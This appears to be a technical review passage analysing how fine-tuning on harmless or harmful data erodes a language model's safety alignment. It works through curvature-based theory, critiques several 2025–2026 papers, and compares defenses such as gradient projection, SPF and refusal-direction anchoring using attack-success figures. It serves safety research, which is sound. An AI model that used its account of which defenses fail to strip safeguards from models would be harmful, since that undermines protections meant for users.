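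Orthogonality to the safety gradient can also provide little protection at the start of fine-tuning. If alignment training has minimized the safety loss, the gradient is close to zero, and almost any step passes the orthogonality test. Suppose the safety loss is $4s^2$ for a single weight $s$, which is currently 0. The gradient is zero, so any change to $s$ is safe according to the first-order argument, but moving $s$ to 0.5 raises the loss to 1. Near such a minimum, the curvature of the loss determines which directions are dangerous.

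### The Alignment Instability Condition

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the sensitive directions by curvature, using the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions on safety examples. The eigenvectors of $F$ with the $d$ largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace, and $P$ projects onto it.

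Harmless fine-tuning often damages safety, which would almost never happen if it moved the weights in a random direction. Only about $d/n$ of the update's squared length would then fall in this subspace, where $n$ is the number of parameters. Springer and colleagues explain the damage with three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. In the formulas, $g$ is the gradient of the task loss and $\nabla g$ is the Hessian of that loss.

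- *Low-rank sensitivity*: the $d$ sensitive directions all have curvature of at least $\lambda$, and the curvatures of all the other directions add up to almost nothing.
- *Initial orthogonality*: the task gradient starts almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
- *Curvature coupling*: the training path bends into the subspace, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

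The third condition is new. Gradient descent moves the weights with velocity $-g$. Because $g$ changes along the path, the weights also have an acceleration, $(\nabla g)\,g$. Even when the velocity points away from the sensitive directions, the acceleration can point towards them.

The first condition is a form of the concentration claim, so Springer and colleagues accept that safety depends on few directions. But they deny that starting fine-tuning orthogonal to those directions keeps a model safe.

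### The fourth-power law

A two-dimensional example, much simpler than the general theorem, shows where the law comes from. Let $s$ be a sensitive direction and $x$ an insensitive one, both starting at 0, and let

$$\mathcal L_s=\tfrac12\lambda s^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{task}}=-x-a\,x\,s.$$

At the starting point, the task gradient has no component along $s$, so training begins by moving along $x$ alone. After a training time $t$, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, $x$ is about $t$. The pull along $s$ is $ax$, which has grown to about $at$, so $s$ has moved by about $\tfrac12at^2$. The safety loss is then

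$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(\tfrac12at^2\right)^2=\frac{\lambda a^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. With $\lambda=8$ and $a=0.1$, the loss is 0.01 at $t=1$, 0.16 at $t=2$ and 2.56 at $t=4$. A provider who tested the model early would see almost no damage.

The general theorem assumes that the aligned model exactly matches the ideal answers on safety examples, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. It also assumes training follows the gradient continuously, whereas real training takes discrete steps, usually with AdamW. The law describes only the onset of damage. If the task gradient starts with a small component $b$ along $s$, the early loss grows with the square of training time, and the fourth-power term dominates only after about $t=2b/a$.

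The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the safety loss is a term in $t^4$ minus an error that can be as large as a multiple of $t^3$. When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is much larger than $t^4$, so the bound can be negative and doesn't show that the loss rises at all.

A change to the example shows that this gap matters. Replace the safety loss with

$$\mathcal L_s=\tfrac12\lambda\,(s-kx^2)^2.$$

The weights with zero safety loss now form a curved valley, $s=kx^2$, instead of a straight one. The curvature at the starting point is the same as before, so all three conditions still hold. But if $k=a/2$, the training path bends the same way as the valley, and the fourth-power term disappears. Contrary to the paper's claim, safety loss is therefore not "structurally inevitable" under the three conditions. If $a=0$ and $k$ is not zero, the path is straight, but the safety loss still grows with the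 fourth power of time. Fourth-power growth in a real model would therefore not show that the curvature of the task loss caused it.

In the curved valley, the sensitive direction rotates as training proceeds. Springer and colleagues say that this rotation adds only constant factors and lower-order corrections. In their appendix, however, the rotation term grows with $t^2$, as the drift does, and they need an extra condition to ensure that the rotation doesn't cancel the drift.

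### Little evidence for the law

Springer and colleagues report two experiments, but neither measures $\gamma$ or tracks the safety loss over time. In the first, they took gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix were much larger than the rest. If each answer supplies one gradient, though, the sample size alone makes the Fisher matrix low-rank, with at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

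In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and scored how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the most damaging datasets from the milder ones. With LoRA, it had no clear relation to harmfulness. The score grows with the square of the update's size, so a large update scores higher than a small one in the same direction. Because it uses only the finished update, it can't distinguish training that turned toward the sensitive subspace partway through from training that moved toward it from the first step.

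The paper reports that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but its table has two exceptions. Llama's mean harmfulness grade was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems.

Researchers may be able to test curvature coupling directly. Springer and colleagues call the second-order analysis computationally prohibitive, but $\gamma$ requires only the product $(\nabla g)\,g$, not the whole Hessian. A researcher could approximate that product by comparing the task gradient before and after moving the weights a short distance along it.

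In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved along two "danger directions" during training. These directions are the updates produced by training on two harmful datasets. The movement was fastest at the start, whereas in the example above, movement along the sensitive direction starts slowly and speeds up. The projection rose from 0 to 6 while a reward model's safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0.

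The theory was meant to explain the late collapse, but the fast start suggests the task gradient overlapped with the danger directions from the beginning. The slowdown is harder to interpret because a falling learning rate would also cause it. The danger directions may not be specific to danger, since Wang and colleagues made them with the same kind of supervised training as the Dolly run. Projecting the weights onto an update from another harmless dataset would test this.

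Zhang and colleagues also found evidence of early overlap in the SPF paper, where the gradients of mathematics and programming tasks opposed the safety gradient more often than they aligned with it. Small conflicts like these could erode safety over many steps, even without the effects of curvature.

The same paper gives attack success after different amounts of ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

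| Model | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |

Each doubling of training multiplied the increase in attack success over the original rate by between 1.3 and 3, far less than the 16 that fourth-power growth would give. These results don't support the idea that damage keeps growing that fast as training continues. They don't refute the law either, because attack success is a different measure from safety loss and five epochs may already be past the onset.

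### Which defenses the argument reaches

The drift theorem is about unconstrained gradient descent, so it applies to a provider who checks that a customer's data has a harmless initial gradient and then trains as usual.

It doesn't apply to a method that projects every step. If each step has no component in a fixed subspace, their sum has none either, regardless of how the task loss curves. In the straight valley, $s$ stays at 0 and the safety loss never rises. This requires projecting the actual weight changes, because AdamW can turn a projected gradient into an update that has a component in the subspace.

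A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change. The table shows the safety loss in the two-dimensional example at $t=4$, with $\lambda=8$ and $a=0.1$.

| Training rule | Straight valley ($k=0$) | Valley bends with the path ($k=0.05$) | Valley bends away ($k=-0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 2.6 | 0.004 | 10.9 |
| Fixed projection | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Direction re-estimated at each small step | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

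When the valley bends with the path, the fixed projection is worse than no projection, because it keeps the weights on a straight line while the valley turns. There is no reason to expect a real task to follow a valley this neatly. The third column shows an equally artificial case, where the fixed projection removes most of the damage.

If every changed matrix is under an exact null-space constraint, the activations of the stored prompts never change, so a projector computed once from them stays valid. Peng and colleagues also compute CWAC's projector only once, but it can go out of date because the unprojected matrices can still change the activations it was built from.

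### Re-estimating the subspace during training

SPF re-estimates its safety directions at each step where the overall task gradient opposes the safety gradient, then removes the task gradient's entire component along those directions.

Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on how much the safety loss can still rise. Let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_u$ be upper limits on the curvature of the safety and task losses, $\eta$ the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the task gradient. The expected rise is at most

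$$\beta_s\,\eta\,\big(\text{reduction in task loss}\big)+\tfrac12\,\beta_s\beta_u\,\eta^3\,T\,\sigma^2.$$

For a fixed training time $\eta T$, both terms shrink as the learning rate falls. A defender who keeps the steps orthogonal to the current safety gradient can therefore make the damage from curvature as small as they like by lowering the learning rate, though training then takes more steps. Springer and colleagues write in their abstract that null-space projections and gradient filtering deal only with the initial snapshot, but they later exempt projections that the defender keeps updating from this criticism.

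The bound assumes that every step is exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient, but SPF only approximates this. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions account for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, so the projection misses the other 15%. The safety gradient is also computed from a single refusal. Finally, the proof covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW.

After five epochs of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with SPF, attack success was 1.9% on Llama, 24.0% on Mistral and 12.4% on Qwen, each within half a percentage point of the original model's rate. With plain fine-tuning, it was at least 95% on all three.

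The results for longer training are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues report that attack success quickly approaches zero on every dataset, which would mean that training on harmful examples makes Mistral much safer than it was originally. They suggest that SPF keeps the steps that improve safety and blocks the others. This makes sense for mathematics data, but training on purely harmful data should produce few steps that improve safety.

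The experiments also don't show that SPF succeeds because it re-estimates its directions. The reported ablations vary the refusal example and the number of directions, but not how often SPF re-estimates the directions. Sun and colleagues tested this in the reverse setting, protecting ordinary abilities during safety training, and found that directions computed only once gave almost no benefit.

Re-estimation is not always practical. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a defense that randomly removes the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. The researchers first tried updating the direction during training, but the new estimates were very unstable. Often, adding the new direction did not cause refusal, or removing it did not stop refusal. They went back to a direction computed in advance, which they found was good enough. Their method may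 have caused some of the instability, since it pushes the model to refuse in other ways.

### How far the directions move

The best measurements of rotation come from activations. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on a mixture of reasoning and general conversation data. They re-estimated the refusal direction at several checkpoints and found that it moved steadily away from the original in all three models. The change was largest in the first epoch, and drift was strong in the layers near the output. Asif and Amiri saw similar movement during harmful fine-tuning, so the drift isn't limited to harmless data.

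Du and colleagues then tried to hold the direction still. For each token of a training answer, they recorded the activation's projection onto the original refusal direction, $z_0=r^\top h_0$, and added a penalty on its later change:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum|z_t-z_0|.$$

The sum runs over all layers and answer tokens. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty typically reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting task performance. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, the model was safer still but learned the task less well. Most of the drift happens early, so Du and colleagues used a strong penalty at first and then returned to ordinary training, which balanced safety and task performance better. They also added about 1,000 safety examples.

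These results suggest that a fixed reference direction can partly stabilize the geometry it comes from, so drift may be less of a problem for a defended model than undefended training suggests. They are weaker evidence that rotation causes the loss of safety, since a penalty that restricts training in general could reduce both rotation and the loss of safety.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which screen prompts for harmful content before another model answers them. They built a 32-dimensional safety subspace from each guard's activations, fine-tuned the guard on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples, and measured the length of the change in its activations inside the subspace as a fraction of the change's total length. The fraction was 0.77 for Granite Guardian, 0.65 for WildGuard and 0.51 for LlamaGuard-3.

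They read the first figure as 77% of the change, but it is a ratio of lengths, so the share of squared length is closer to 59%. All three values are far above chance, since a random 32-dimensional subspace of LlamaGuard-3's 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.09. But the subspace comes from only 58 distinct prompts and mostly follows the directions in which their activations vary, so a change unrelated to safety could also fall largely inside it.

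The most dramatic result, for Granite Guardian, is also the least reliable. After fine-tuning, its refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and all its answers were ambiguous. The distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly 0.00, as was the cosine similarity between its new and old activations. A model that returned a vector of zeros for every prompt would produce these values, so a numerical failure is at least as likely as a collapse of safety geometry. The results for WildGuard are more believable. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by LlamaGuard-3.

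Hossain and colleagues kept the subspace fixed, so they measured movement within it but not whether the subspace rotated. The amount of movement was also a poor guide to safety. Their defense penalizes movement within the subspace. It cut WildGuard's attack success to 3.6%, but movement was almost the same with the defense (17.17) as without it (17.21). Lu and colleagues also found that harmless training moved a model's activations further than their constrained harmful training did.

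Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning hardly changes the geometry of a model's loss on harmful prompts. They computed this loss while moving the model's weights along two directions, and compared the resulting surfaces before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. For Llama-3-8B, the pattern of curvature differed by 1.46% on harmful prompts, compared with 20.37% on general instructions. Across six models, the losses on individual harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995, while the correlations for ordinary examples never exceeded 0.55.

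These measurements don't rule out rotation. Bach and colleagues chose the two directions separately for each model, so similar surfaces could lie along different directions in the weights. Also, their harmful examples are requests without answers, and how well a model predicts the wording of a request may have little to do with whether it refuses. A more direct test would project out the original directions and newly estimated ones separately at several points in a long training run, and compare how much refusal each projection preserves.
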